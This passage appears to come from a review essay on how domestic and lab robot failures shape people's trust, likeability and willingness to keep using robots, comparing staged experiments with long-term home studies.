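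Kannan and colleagues also ran a small test with a robot that fetched kitchen items. People rated a robot that got two items wrong and then one right higher for likeability and trust than a correct robot or a completely faulty one. But the differences were not statistically significant, and the published averages suggest each group had only about three people. The errors always came first, so people may have liked the improvement more than the errors.

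Other evidence conflicts with this. The Hertfordshire visitors rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy, and the fetching robot that got everything wrong did no better than the correct one. The type of error probably matters, since a wrong gesture can be charming and leaves no mess to clean up. People can also like a robot without trusting it with chores such as carrying a full glass.

A robot's manner may matter more to people than its errors. Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016) describes a test with a humanoid assistant called BERT2. It reports that people were likely to find an expressive robot more satisfying to work with, and to trust it more, even if it made mistakes. But some people might lie to such a robot to spare its feelings. If an owner tells a robot that a badly folded towel looks fine, the company may record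 the task as a success.

### What changes at home

People who bet on the robot arm could lose $2, but none of their belongings. At home, ranking the failures by how much the owner loses could almost reverse their order in the experiment. A robot that can't grip a bottle leaves it on the table, but if a robot throws away a thermos, its owner loses it unless someone checks the bin in time. Customer reviews support the experiment only loosely. Technical failures lowered star ratings the most, but many were lasting breakdowns, which are much more serious than a single failed grasp.

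Some home studies support the finding that success restores confidence. The man in Lausanne whose vacuum kept getting stuck became a regular user once he had fixed the causes. But participants in the betting experiment had to watch two more videos, whereas an owner can stop using a robot after its first failure. Wilson and colleagues found that few residents in Stockton came back to the robot barista for a second coffee, so it had little chance to gain their confidence. One Atlanta household gave up on its Roomba after frequent failures, which fits the evidence that confidence is harder to restore after repeated errors.

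Owners can also stop a robot before it has a chance to correct itself. Violette and colleagues note that a person who sees the arm pick up the stapler might stop it and never see it succeed with the bottle. People in the Swiss study often switched off their vacuums before the end of a run. Researchers could learn more by letting participants intervene. Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025) come closer to this in *Human strategies for correcting ‘human-robot’ errors during a laundry sorting task* by studying how people communicate when something goes wrong during a shared chore.

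Home studies suggest that explanations help, though none tested this directly. The women who lived with Hobbit couldn't find out from the robot why a reminder hadn't come. In Italy, the man whose robot woke him at midnight kept it after technicians explained the cause, but they had also changed the software.

People also accept an explanation more easily when somebody else is at fault. After a story in which the robot had to guess which drink to bring, one reader blamed the user for being unclear. Cameron, Castle-Green and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Domestic Robot Failure Outcomes*, cite research showing that people trust a robot less when told that its failure was their own fault. An owner who learns that they gave a bad instruction may therefore be less forgiving than that reader. Cameron and colleagues also argue that experiments with staged failures usually measure how people's opinions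 change without finding out why.

The evidence on obedience is mixed. Some women used Hobbit because they thought the researchers expected it, much as some Hertfordshire visitors obeyed because they were in an experiment. But residents in the Giraff-X trial objected to badly timed requests to weigh themselves. They knew their own routines, while the Hertfordshire visitors were in an unfamiliar house. Nobody seems to have tested whether people would follow a harmful instruction from a robot they had lived with for months. Salem and colleagues would like people to be studied without their knowledge, but accept that no ethics board would approve it.

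Home studies give the least support to the idea that errors make a robot likeable. Atlanta families made excuses for their Roombas, but mostly in the first month. One of Tau's customers found the robot's clumsiness almost endearing, but the robot was there for only an hour. After three weeks with Hobbit, most users felt more negative about dealing with robots than before.
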